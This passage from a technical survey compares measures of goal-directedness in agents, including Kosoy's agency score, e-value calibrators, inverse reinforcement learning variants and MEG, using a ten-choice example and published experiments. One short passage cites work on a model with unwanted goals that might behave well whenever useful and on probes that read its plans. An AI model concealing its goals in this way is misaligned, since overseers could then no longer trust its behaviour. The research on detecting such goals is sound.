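*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains the requirement with a bet. A skeptic who doubts that the choices are random pays one dollar and receives $1/r$ dollars if the p-value is $r$ or less, and nothing otherwise. In the ten-choice example, the skeptic could bet on at least nine Rs. The bet pays \$93.09 with probability 11/1,024, so it is fair. But $1/p$ is the payoff to a skeptic who chooses the bet after seeing the result. With Count's eleven possible bets, this skeptic would receive an average of \$4.76 per dollar even if the choices were coin flips. Choosing the bet in advance amounts to fixing the threshold $t$ in advance.

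A calibrator is a function that converts every p-value into a valid e-value. Vovk and Wang show that a decreasing function is a calibrator if and only if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. Therefore, no calibrator exceeds $1/p$ at any point. A calibrator can equal $1/p$ at one chosen p-value, but only if it keeps that same value for all smaller p-values and is zero for all larger ones, which is again a threshold fixed in advance. One calibrator is $-\ln p$, which is Kosoy's agency score $g$ measured with natural logarithms. Using it as the likelihood ratio, in place of the $2^g$ in her rule, would give Count a ratio of 4.53.

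These corrections matter in the example because Count takes three more bits to describe than Constant, so it needs a likelihood ratio above 8 to rank above it.

| How one measures the evidence for Count | Ratio |
|---|---|
| $1/p$, with the threshold chosen afterwards | 93.1 |
| Maximum-entropy model with the best $\beta$ | 39.7 |
| $1/p$ after normalizing | 19.6 |
| Average over the eleven thresholds | 11.5 |
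| The calibrator $p^{-1/2}-1$ | 8.65 |
| Vovk–Sellke bound | 7.55 |
| The calibrator $-\ln p$ | 4.53 |
| Average of $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ over all $\kappa$ | 4.26 |

Whether Count beats Constant therefore depends on the calibrator, but this doesn't make Constant the right answer. A calibrator has to work for any p-value from any test, so it can't incorporate what the observer knows about how an agent would pursue Count. The maximum-entropy model does incorporate such knowledge. Its ratio of 39.7 is five times the Vovk–Sellke bound, but it is a legitimate likelihood ratio once $\beta$ is fixed.

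The bound assumes a particular family of densities, so it doesn't apply to the maximum-entropy model. Under the member of this family that best fits Count's p-value, 63% of agents do worse than the observed one. Under the best-fitting maximum-entropy model, only 26% of agents get fewer than nine Rs. The maximum-entropy model puts less probability on poor performance, which leaves more for the sequence that the agent played.

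Sellke and colleagues recommend their calibration for testing a null hypothesis without an explicit alternative. If there is an alternative, they prefer to calculate the odds directly, partly because the calibration is still biased against the null hypothesis. An observer who uses Kosoy's criterion is between these two cases, because the utility function ranks policies but doesn't give the probability that an agent with that goal would follow each one.

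A p-value also depends on what might have happened but didn't. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a coin that lands heads, heads, tails and then heads five times. The p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. The likelihood ratio between a biased coin and a fair one is the same under both plans. Similarly, an observer who doesn't know why the agent stopped after ten choices can't calculate $p(U)$ without deciding when the random policies would have stopped. But the observer can calculate the noisy maximizer's likelihood ratio under Count from the ten choices alone.

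### Chernoff's inequality

Count's ratio under the maximum-entropy model stays below 93.1 for every $\beta$, and the reason is general. Consider the exponential model over whole policies, with $\xi$ as its baseline:

$$P_\beta(\pi\,|\,U) = \frac{\xi(\pi)\,e^{\beta U(\pi)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\xi}\left[e^{\beta U(\pi')}\right]}.$$

If $\xi$ is uniform and every action has a certain outcome, this is the distribution that maximum-entropy IRL gives to trajectories. Dividing by $\xi(\pi^*)$ gives the likelihood ratio for the agent's policy,

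$$\Lambda_\beta(U) = \frac{e^{\beta U(\pi^*)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\xi}\left[e^{\beta U(\pi)}\right]}.$$

The policies that do at least as well as the agent have total probability $p(U)$ under $\xi$. If $\beta\geq 0$, each of them has $e^{\beta U(\pi)} \geq e^{\beta U(\pi^*)}$, and no other policy contributes a negative amount to the average. The denominator is therefore at least $p(U)\,e^{\beta U(\pi^*)}$, and so

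$$\Lambda_\beta(U) \leq \frac{1}{p(U)} \qquad\text{for every } \beta\geq 0.$$

This is Chernoff's inequality, which statisticians normally use in the other direction, to show that a tail probability is small.

One can read the gap between the two sides as a difference in how they count. With $N$ equally likely policies, $1/p(U)$ is $N$ divided by the number of policies that do at least as well as the agent. The exponential ratio is $N$ divided by a softer count,

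$$\sum_\pi e^{\beta\,[U(\pi)-U(\pi^*)]},$$

in which a policy that ties with the agent counts as one, a better policy as more than one, and a worse policy as a fraction. Ramdas and Wang describe a statistic of the same kind, the soft-rank e-value, for comparing an observed result with randomly generated ones. They prove the same inequality for it.

For Count, the best fit is $\beta=\ln 9$, so each extra R multiplies a sequence's weight by nine. The sequence of ten Rs then counts as 9, the ten sequences with nine Rs as 1 each, and the 45 sequences with eight Rs as one ninth each. Adding the remaining sequences brings the soft count to 25.8, compared with an ordinary count of 11. Dividing 1,024 by the soft and ordinary counts gives 39.7 and 93.1 respectively.

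If the agent's policy is optimal for $U$, no policy counts as more than one, and the fractions for the worse policies shrink to zero as $\beta$ grows, so the exponential ratio approaches $1/p(U)$. Copy's ratio approaches 1,024 and Last's approaches 2, while Constant's is 1 for every $\beta$. Count is the only one of the four utilities that the agent failed to maximize, and the only one for which a gap between Kosoy's ratio and the exponential ratio remains even at the best $\beta$. For goals that the agent failed to maximize, Kosoy's rule gives a higher ratio than the exponential model does at its best $\beta$.

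The gap between the agency score and the likelihood ratio matters less for longer behavior, at least for goals like Count. If an agent goes right 900 times out of 1,000, its agency score at Count is 535 bits under a uniform $\xi$, while the exponential model with the best $\beta$ gives a likelihood ratio of 531 bits. In the ten-choice example, the gap is 1.2 bits and the agency score is only 6.5 bits.

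The same bound holds for any model, exponential or not, in which the ratio of $P(\pi|U)$ to $\xi(\pi)$ never falls as the value of $\pi$ rises. If the agent's policy has ratio $\Lambda$, every policy that does at least as well has a ratio of at least $\Lambda$, so together they have a probability of at least $p(U)\,\Lambda$ under the model. This probability can't exceed 1, so $\Lambda \leq 1/p(U)$. The threshold model with $t = U(\pi^*)$ reaches this limit. Kosoy's rule thus gives each goal the highest likelihood ratio that any such model allows, with the model chosen separately for each goal after the behavior is observed.

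### Models that choose step by step

Bayesian IRL can exceed the limit because its softmax on optimal Q-values sometimes makes a worse policy more probable than a better one. For example, an agent first picks one of two branches and then one of two outcomes on that branch. The first branch has outcomes worth 10 and 9.99, and the second has outcomes worth 9.98 and 0. The agent picks the second branch and gets 9.98.

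This is the third best of four paths. A uniform $\xi$ does at least as well with probability $p(U) = 3/4$, so $1/p(U) = 1.33$. Under Bayesian IRL with $\beta=2$, the two branches have optimal Q-values of 10 and 9.98, so the agent picks the second with probability 0.49. Once there, it almost certainly avoids the outcome worth 0, so the whole path also has probability 0.49, which is 1.96 times the 1/4 it has under $\xi$.

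The best path, worth 10, has a probability of only 0.26 because the agent is almost equally likely to take the outcome worth 9.99. On the second branch, no other outcome is close enough in value to share the probability. The softmax favored the separate route on Ziebart and colleagues' map for the same reason. The exponential model over whole paths gives the path worth 9.98 a ratio of 1.31, just under the limit.

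Maximum causal entropy can also exceed the limit if outcomes are random. Suppose chance puts the agent in a common situation 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. The better action is worth 0.2 more than the worse one in the common situation and 1 more in the rare one. Erring only in the common situation loses 0.18 on average, and erring only in the rare one loses 0.1. The policy that errs only in the common situation is therefore the third best of four, and $1/p(U)$ is again 1.33. Its likelihood ratio at $\beta=2$ is 1.41, because the model weights each error by the value lost in the situation where the agent makes it, however rare that situation is.

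In the ten-choice example, neither method exceeds the limit. Bayesian IRL comes closest on Last, where its ratio is 1.76 and the limit is 2. Its ratio for Copy is 288, well below the limit of 1,024.

### Rank or size of loss

Kosoy's criterion depends only on how the agent's policy ranks among random policies. Suppose we change Count so that ten Rs score 1,000 and every other sequence keeps its old score. The same eleven sequences do at least as well as RRRRRRRLRR, so its agency score is still 6.54 bits, even though the single L now loses the agent 991 points instead of one.

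The change has a large effect under the exponential model. At $\beta=2$, an agent with this goal would almost never miss the tenth R. A lower $\beta$ makes the miss more likely, but it also makes the agent care less about the difference between one R and nine. No value of $\beta$ gives the observed sequence a likelihood ratio above 1.003, so nine Rs are hardly any evidence for the altered goal.

The exponential model's conclusion seems right if the agent can respond to the stakes. People who stand to lose a fortune by pressing the wrong button usually check which one they are about to press. An agent that valued ten Rs so highly would have taken more care, and the fact that this one didn't is evidence that it has some other goal. Kosoy's rule doesn't use this evidence, but it also doesn't require the observer to estimate how the agent's errors depend on the stakes, or to assume it through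 $\beta$.

If a faulty button turns every eighth choice into an L, the error is equally likely whether it loses one point or 991, so a model based on the size of the loss leads to the wrong conclusion. Repeated runs compound the mistake, which is why Bayesian IRL came to favor Copy after four runs. The threshold model instead draws a policy once, including the faulty button, and the agent follows it in every run. Later runs with the same sequence therefore add no evidence, and under Kosoy's rule Count stays ahead of Copy by about 47 to 1.

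## Two hybrids that measure agency with inverse reinforcement learning

The likelihood ratios so far have all compared a goal with random choice. But a clock's behavior is also far from random, and it can be explained without a goal. Two published methods use IRL to test whether a system pursues a goal or to measure how strongly it does. *Agents and Devices* compares goals with mechanical explanations of the same behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares goals with random choice, as Kosoy does, but without a penalty for complicated goals.

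### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that an observer can predict a system's behavior from the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance, or by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, which he called the intentional stance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the function it optimizes.

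A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without any search. It is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

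Let $y$ be the system's actions and $x$ its observations. The device hypothesis $M_d$ is a weighted average of many input-output rules $d$, and the agent hypothesis $M_g$ is a weighted average over goals $u$:

$$M_d(y|x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y|x), \qquad M_g(y|x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y|x).$$

Each hypothesis starts with probability one half, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,y,x) = \frac{M_g(y|x)}{M_g(y|x)+M_d(y|x)}.$$

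The agents are ε-greedy. They take a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise pick one of the remaining actions at random, so a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. The observer doesn't know $\epsilon$ and averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are $A$ actions, exactly one of them is best at each of $T$ steps, and the agent makes $m$ mistakes, then

$$\pi_u(y|x) = \int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{T-m}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{A-1}\right)^m d\epsilon = \frac{1}{(A-1)^m\,(T+1)\binom{T}{m}}.$$

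For Count in the ten-choice example, $A=2$, $T=10$ and $m=1$, so RRRRRRRLRR has probability 1/110, which is 9.3 times its probability under coin flips. Whether this makes the system an agent depends on which devices the observer considers. In the table, Count is the only possible goal.

| Device hypothesis | Probability of RRRRRRRLRR | Probability that the system is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 1/1,024 | 0.90 |
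| A rule that reacts to the previous choice, with unknown probabilities | 1/288 | 0.72 |
| A coin with an unknown bias | 1/110 | 0.50 |

The value in the last row is exactly one half because an ε-greedy agent that pursues Count is equivalent to a biased coin. It plays R with probability $1-\epsilon$ at every step, whatever happened before, so observing more choices wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions. The rule that reacts to the previous choice includes the biased coin as a special case, but it also spreads its probability over patterns that don't appear in this sequence, so it fits a little worse.

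### The maze experiments

Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle through a grid maze with four colored balloons and calculated the probability of its path under the device hypothesis and the agent hypothesis. A device's move depends only on its last move and on whether the cell ahead is a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons, which gives 24 possible contexts and about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The device hypothesis updates its move probabilities separately for each context. On the first visit to a context, each of the four moves has probability 1/4, and after ten visits that all led to the same move, that move has probability 11/14. The agent hypothesis has four possible goals, one per balloon, with equal weights.

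One path changes direction halfway. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues used a switching prior, under which the agent changes its goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. If the agent never switches, this prior lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\ln(t+1)$, which is small.

The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

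| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | practically 0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | practically 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | practically 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

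For the wall-following path, the published posterior implies a gap of 17.2 between the two hypotheses, while the published likelihoods imply 25.5. One of them must be wrong, but either figure favors the hypothesis that a device produced the path.

The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's path in more detail than a goal of avoiding walls does. That goal was also missing from the list of goals used for the agent hypothesis. The path that switches balloons shows how much this list matters. Without the switching prior, that path's agent figure is 92.1, so the device hypothesis would have been clearly favored, and a system that plainly went after two balloons in turn would have been classified as a device.

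The random path shows that when only two hypotheses are compared, one can get a high posterior despite fitting poorly. Uniform choice among four moves for 100 steps has a negative log-likelihood of $100\ln 4 = 138.6$, which is lower than that of either hypothesis. The device hypothesis gets a posterior of 0.92 only because it fits slightly less badly than the other. If uniform choice had been a third hypothesis with the same prior, its posterior would have been about 20 times that of the device hypothesis.

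### A random baseline or a device

The device hypothesis does a similar job to Kosoy's baseline distribution $\xi$. If we use the same distribution for both, the odds that the system is an agent are

$$\frac{M_g(y|x)}{M_d(y|x)} = \sum_u w_u\,\frac{\pi_u(y|x)}{\xi(y|x)},$$

a weighted average of likelihood ratios. The variant of Kosoy's score that averages over goals has the same form, with $1/p(u)$ in place of the ratio. A $\xi$ that favors short programs also protects both methods against the clock.

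But the two methods can respond in opposite ways to the same change in $\xi$. In the earlier example, half of the baseline's probability is uniform and the other half goes to four simple patterns, including all R. This change lowered Kosoy's $1/p$ for Count from 93.1 to 7.7, because a random policy now often plays ten Rs and outperforms the agent. In *Agents and Devices*, it raises Count's likelihood ratio from 9.3 to 18.6, because none of the four patterns produces RRRRRRRLRR and the device hypothesis therefore gives that sequence half as much probability as before. Kosoy's criterion measures how easily something without a goal could have done this well, while *Agents and Devices* measures how likely it was to do exactly this. The second test is fairer if the device hypothesis is realistic, but misleading if the hypothesis leaves out the obvious mechanism, such as a button that usually sticks.

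Orseau and colleagues would ideally use every computable device, weighted by $2^{-\ell}$ for a program of length $\ell$. But for any goal $u$, one of these devices computes the best action for $u$, and its program is only a constant number of bits $c$ longer than the description of $u$. The odds in favor of an agent can therefore never exceed $2^c$, however purposeful the behavior. Kosoy had the same problem, and her first solution was to penalize computation.

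Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computation time too, with a speed prior that gives less weight to slow programs. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the time it spends planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate by weighting goals by $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, but they offer the factor of two only as an example. The maze experiments use a small class of devices and four hand-picked goals, none of them like Copy, so they don't show whether the universal version would work.

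Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, return to a uniform baseline and don't test for any particular goal. They draw reward functions at random, find a near-optimal policy for each, and compare how often this procedure produces the observed policy with how often a uniform draw does. A classifier trained on policies from both sources estimates the ratio. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stays put, since policies that optimize some reward tend to keep moving to states with more options. The ten choices between L and R offer no such clue. With independent random rewards for L and R at each step, all 1,024 sequences are equally likely to be optimal, so the ratio is 1 for each.

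### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett. They propose that a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimizing that function predicts its behavior. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To predict behavior from $U$ without assuming that the system is good at it, they consider every expected utility that some policy attains. For each of these levels they take the policy that attains it with the greatest causal entropy. In a Markov decision process, these policies are the solutions $\pi_\beta$ of the soft Bellman equations as the inverse temperature runs from $-\infty$ to $\infty$. MEG is the log-likelihood of the best one, measured from uniform choice:

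$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t|s_t) - \log\frac{1}{A}\right)\right].$$

In the running example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log-likelihood of −0.50 nats, while a uniform guess gets −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, which is exactly one bit.

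If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG takes the maximum over a class $\mathcal{U}$ of candidates:

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U\in\mathcal{U}} \text{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

The class can consist of every utility function of some target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties that one would want from such a measure.

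- MEG doesn't change if one multiplies $U$ by a nonzero number or adds a constant. A model with fixed $\beta$ fails this test. At $\beta=1$, the mouse that always finds the cheese has a log-likelihood of −0.13 under $U$ and −0.018 under $2U$, as if rewriting the scale had made it keener.
- MEG is never negative. It is zero for uniformly random behavior, and its maximum is $\log A$ for each decision. A policy that is uniquely optimal for $U$ reaches this maximum.
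- MEG is zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect.
- Suppose that the decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one. MEG for the earlier variable is then at least as high as for the later one. An agent that cares about next week will therefore look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, and the score can't show that tomorrow is only a means.

Because the scale factor in the first property may be negative, a system that does as badly as possible at $U$ gets the same MEG as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than random. The likelihood in *Agents and Devices* has a similar flaw because $\epsilon$ can be as high as 1. In the ten-choice example, ten Ls are as probable under Count as ten Rs.

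### MEG for the ten choices

For Count, the maximum-entropy likelihood ratio at the best $\beta$ is 39.7. MEG is the logarithm of this ratio, which is 3.68 in natural-log units, or 5.31 bits.

| Utility | $g(U)$ in bits | MEG in bits | $K(U)$ in bits | MEG minus $K(U)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Count | 6.54 | 5.31 | 4 | 1.31 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Copy | 10 | 10 | 13 | −3 |

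MEG and Kosoy's $g$ agree on the three utilities that the agent maximized. For Count, MEG is lower, as Chernoff's inequality requires when $\beta$ is positive. The two measures disagree on a utility that counts Ls. Almost every random sequence has at least one L, so $g$ is 0.001 bits, but MEG fits a negative $\beta$ and is again 5.31 bits.

The last column subtracts $K(U)$, which MacDermott and colleagues don't do. Without that subtraction, Copy scores highest. If the target variable is the whole sequence of choices, every deterministic sequence scores 10 bits, even one generated by coin flips. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the target, and they mention a penalty on complex utilities as an alternative.

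Leaving out the actions helps, but it doesn't remove the preference for a tailor-made goal. If the target is the number of Rs, the highest-scoring utility is "exactly nine Rs". It scores $\log_2(1{,}024/10) = 6.68$ bits because only ten sequences satisfy it. Under MEG, it beats Count by 1.37 bits, however long its description is. With Kosoy's prior, it would score at least as high as Count only if its description were no more than 1.37 bits longer.

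Picking the best $\beta$ after seeing the data also biases the estimate of MEG upward. MacDermott and colleagues describe the average over observed trajectories as an unbiased estimate, but this is true only when $\beta$ is fixed in advance. For example, the true MEG of a fair coin toward Count is zero, but the estimate from a single run of ten flips averages 0.77 bits. The bias disappears as the number of runs grows, but it matters for an observer with only a few.

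### Measurements beside a cliff

The algorithm that computes MEG for a known utility is the fitting procedure of maximum-entropy IRL, with $\beta$ as the only parameter. If the utility is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and fits the network's parameters along with $\beta$. This search may stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from one top corner to the other. Each step subtracts 1 point, the goal square adds 10, and each cliff square along the top row subtracts 10. Wind blows the agent one square toward the cliff 30% of the time. In one experiment, they extended the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time, in natural-log units.

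| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, in line with the idea behind Kosoy's criterion. The score for an unknown utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and fits the agent's behavior just as well, so taking the maximum selects it, much as it selected "exactly nine Rs". In the first row, the search over utilities found one that scored lower than the true reward, which suggests that the search missed the best utility.

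In another experiment, the agent took random actions a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. At $\epsilon=0.1$, MEG for the true reward was only 2.4, apparently down from 37.8 for the optimal policy, while MEG for an unknown utility was still 26.1. MacDermott and colleagues emphasize that both scores fall toward zero as $\epsilon$ rises, but the size of the first drop is more surprising. The cliff is a likely explanation, because the agent slips beside it as often as anywhere else, while a noisy maximizer would slip there much less. Only a low $\beta$ fits those slips, and a low $\beta$ also predicts poor choices everywhere else. So an agent that acts well 90% of the time can score close to zero because its mistakes are distributed differently from a noisy maximizer's.

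### Objections and later work

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases against MEG are weak. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, and in a maze where every path ends in the same black hole, and worry that random behavior would look optimal. But in both mazes all policies have the same expected utility, so the only maximum-entropy policy is the uniform one and MEG is zero whatever the mouse does.

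Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse's behavior in a single maze may fit wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or just wanting to stop being hungry, and MEG favors whichever goal is hardest to achieve by accident. They also note that both the goal and the best strategy become hard to define when several agents respond to one another, as when a mouse sees another walk away from the cheese and has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

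MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong ones. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any verdict on agency depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which variables one uses, and what one counts as a meaningful goal. For instance, one could say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° wants the room at 20°. *Agents and Devices* makes this dependence explicit by defining the probability relative to an observer with a given list of devices and goals.

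*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) questions whether one can separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, under the name McGill. The 2025 paper proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the unique optimum for some combination of goal and environment. This extends the lesson of Copy to systems that respond to inputs, so an observer can't find non-agents by looking for deterministic systems that optimize nothing, because no such systems exist. The theorem doesn't rule out a comparison based on simplicity, though, which is what the weights in *Agents and Devices* were for.

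A different objection concerns ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose first author also worked on MEG, argue that earlier measures confuse how hard a system tries with how capable it is. They divide the system's gain over random choice by the gain it could have made with full use of its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best within its ability}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

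In the ten-choice example, an agent that could have played ten Rs gets $(9-5)/(10-5)=0.8$ for Count. If a faulty button had limited it to nine, it would get 1. MEG and $g$ are the same in both cases.

The hard part is finding out what the system is capable of. Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks of unknown height, and tested the necessary skills separately. Most models did worse than their skills allowed, often because they took too few measurements of each block. But this definition needs a stated goal, so it can't be used to infer which goal a system has.

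Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that a system with unwanted goals might behave well whenever that is useful to it. They studied a language model that walks through a grid to a goal square. When they placed a useless key in the grid, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Under an ε-greedy model, those moves would count as random errors, despite their clear pattern. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves.

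MacDermott and colleagues had suggested combining the two approaches by measuring MEG for utility functions that take a network's internal states as input. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar method, which fits a maximum-entropy model to a language model's moves. The value of each state is a weighted sum of the network's activations for that state, and the fit is done separately for activations from before and after the model reasons. To keep the fit simple, the method compares actions only by the value of the state they lead to next. Because the features that define the candidate goals come from the network itself, the observer doesn't have to guess them.

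## What each method must be given: data, environment model and candidate goals

In the ten-choice example, the observer had the agent's complete policy, a fully predictable environment and a list of four candidate goals. Real observers usually lack at least one of these, and the methods differ in how well they work without it.

### A few actions or a whole policy

Bayesian IRL works with whatever actions the observer has seen. Its likelihood has one factor for each observed choice, so situations the agent never reached don't affect it. Suppose the observer sees only the first three of the ten choices, RRR. Under Count at $\beta=2$, the likelihood ratio is $(0.881/0.5)^3 = 5.5$, and the observer doesn't have to assume anything about the other seven choices. The maximum-entropy model gives the same ratio, but its original fitting procedure needs complete trajectories because it compares total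 feature counts.

Kosoy's criterion compares $U(\pi^*)$ with the values of random policies, and $U(\pi^*)$ depends on everything the agent would do. With a uniform $\xi$, the agency score for Count after RRR therefore depends on what the observer assumes about the rest of the agent's behavior.

| Assumption about the last seven choices | Expected number of Rs | Sequences that do as well | $g$ in bits |
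|---|---|---|---|
| All R | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Coin flips | 6.5 | 176 | 2.54 |
| All L | 3 | 968 | 0.08 |

Count takes 4 bits to describe, so its net score could be anywhere from about −3.9 to 6, and the three observed choices are consistent with every case. The problem gets much worse if the agent can observe something. If a light turns red or green before each choice, a deterministic policy has to specify a response to each of $2+4+\dots+1{,}024 = 2{,}046$ sequences of colors, and a single run reveals ten of them.

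To apply the criterion after seeing only a few actions, the observer therefore has to add a rule for the unseen ones. One option is the threshold model, which draws policies from $\xi$ until one has a value of at least $t$. Of the 11 sequences with at least nine Rs, eight begin with RRR, so at $t=9$ the likelihood ratio is $8\times 8/11 = 5.8$. At $t=10$ it is 8, the highest possible, so an observer who picks the best-fitting threshold assumes that the agent will play perfectly from then on. An observer who averages over the eleven thresholds is more cautious and gets a ratio of 2.7.

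Kosoy's design for an AI that infers its user's goals instead picks the program with the highest net score. In effect, the design fills in missing information with whatever makes the system look most like an agent.

The physicalist version of the criterion also requires the agent's source code. Kosoy thinks the code may play only a minor role, since it mainly locates the agent in the universe. But she doesn't consider this version purely behavioral. The agent can use a computer, which she calls the envelope. Asking it to run a program is an action and the result is an observation, so the agent's policy includes how it works things out, which Kosoy compares to its conscious thoughts. Two chess players who make identical moves have different policies if one searches for its moves on the envelope and the other looks them up in memory. An observer who sees only the board lacks part of the data.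 The observer also has to specify which signals to the envelope stand for which programs, and Kosoy suggests that the score may need a penalty for complicated specifications.

### What would have happened otherwise

All three methods need predictions about the effects of actions that the agent didn't take. Bayesian IRL needs them to compute optimal Q-values, and maximum-entropy IRL needs them to compute expected features. An observer with a simulator can estimate those features by running the policy many times. Kosoy's criterion needs the value of any policy that $\xi$ might produce, and most of these policies behave nothing like the agent.

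The agent that goes right 900 times out of 1,000 scores 535 bits at Count under a uniform $\xi$. Suppose the observer's model wrongly includes a shortcut in which one particular series of 20 opening choices, beginning with L, earns all 1,000 points whatever the agent does next. A random policy finds the shortcut with probability $2^{-20}$, so the agency score drops from 535 bits to 20. The agent went right at the first choice, so the observer never saw the shortcut tried.

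Bayesian IRL loses less than one bit of evidence from the same mistake. Both L and R can now lead to 1,000 points at the first choice, so the agent's choice of R there is no longer evidence. The agent can't reach the shortcut after that, so the other 999 choices count as before. The maximum-entropy model has the same weakness as Kosoy's criterion, because by Chernoff's inequality its likelihood ratio can't exceed $1/p(U)$. Both methods depend on the whole set of policies, so an error about a tiny fraction of them can change the result if an even smaller fraction does as well as the agent.

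In another respect, Kosoy's criterion can work with a less accurate model, because it uses only the ranking of policies. A model of driving can be badly wrong about how harmful a crash is, as long as it ranks crashing below what the driver achieved.

### Whose beliefs?

The environment model might describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Suppose a machine gives coffee for L and tea for R. The agent wants coffee but believes R gives coffee. It plays RRRRRRRLRR and sees the ten cups only at the end.

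An observer who knows how the machine works compares the goals "one point per coffee" and "one point per tea". At $\beta=2$, either noisy-maximizer model favors tea by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million. Kosoy's criterion favors tea by a factor of only 93, because 11 sequences produce at least nine teas and 1,023 produce at least one coffee. If the observer used the agent's beliefs about the machine instead, both methods would favor coffee by the same factors.

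IRL usually assumes that the agent knows the environment as well as the observer does. Kosoy's physicalist definition takes the prior $\zeta$ as given, so the observer has to decide whose beliefs it represents. ADAM avoids this choice by inferring the beliefs along with the goal.

Treating the beliefs as unknown makes the observer less confident, but it doesn't reveal the goal. Suppose the two drinks are equally likely goals and the agent has a 1% chance of having the buttons mixed up. An agent that wants tea and has correct beliefs presses the same button as one that wants coffee and has the buttons mixed up, so the odds stay at about 99 to 1 in favor of tea, however many presses the observer sees. The observer could learn more if the agent could look into the cups, because an agent that saw tea after its first press and kept pressing R probably wanted tea.

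### How wrong assumptions distort the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions still let IRL infer an acceptable reward. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, so no errors come from a lack of data. The reward for a step may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The inferred reward must rank all policies as the true reward does under the stricter of their two standards, but need only give the same optimal policies under the weaker one.

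| Assumed behavior | Errors that preserve the ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Softmax on optimal Q-values, as in Bayesian IRL | A wrong $\beta$ | The agent may choose in any way that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong $\beta$ | A wrong $\beta$, and others with no simple description |

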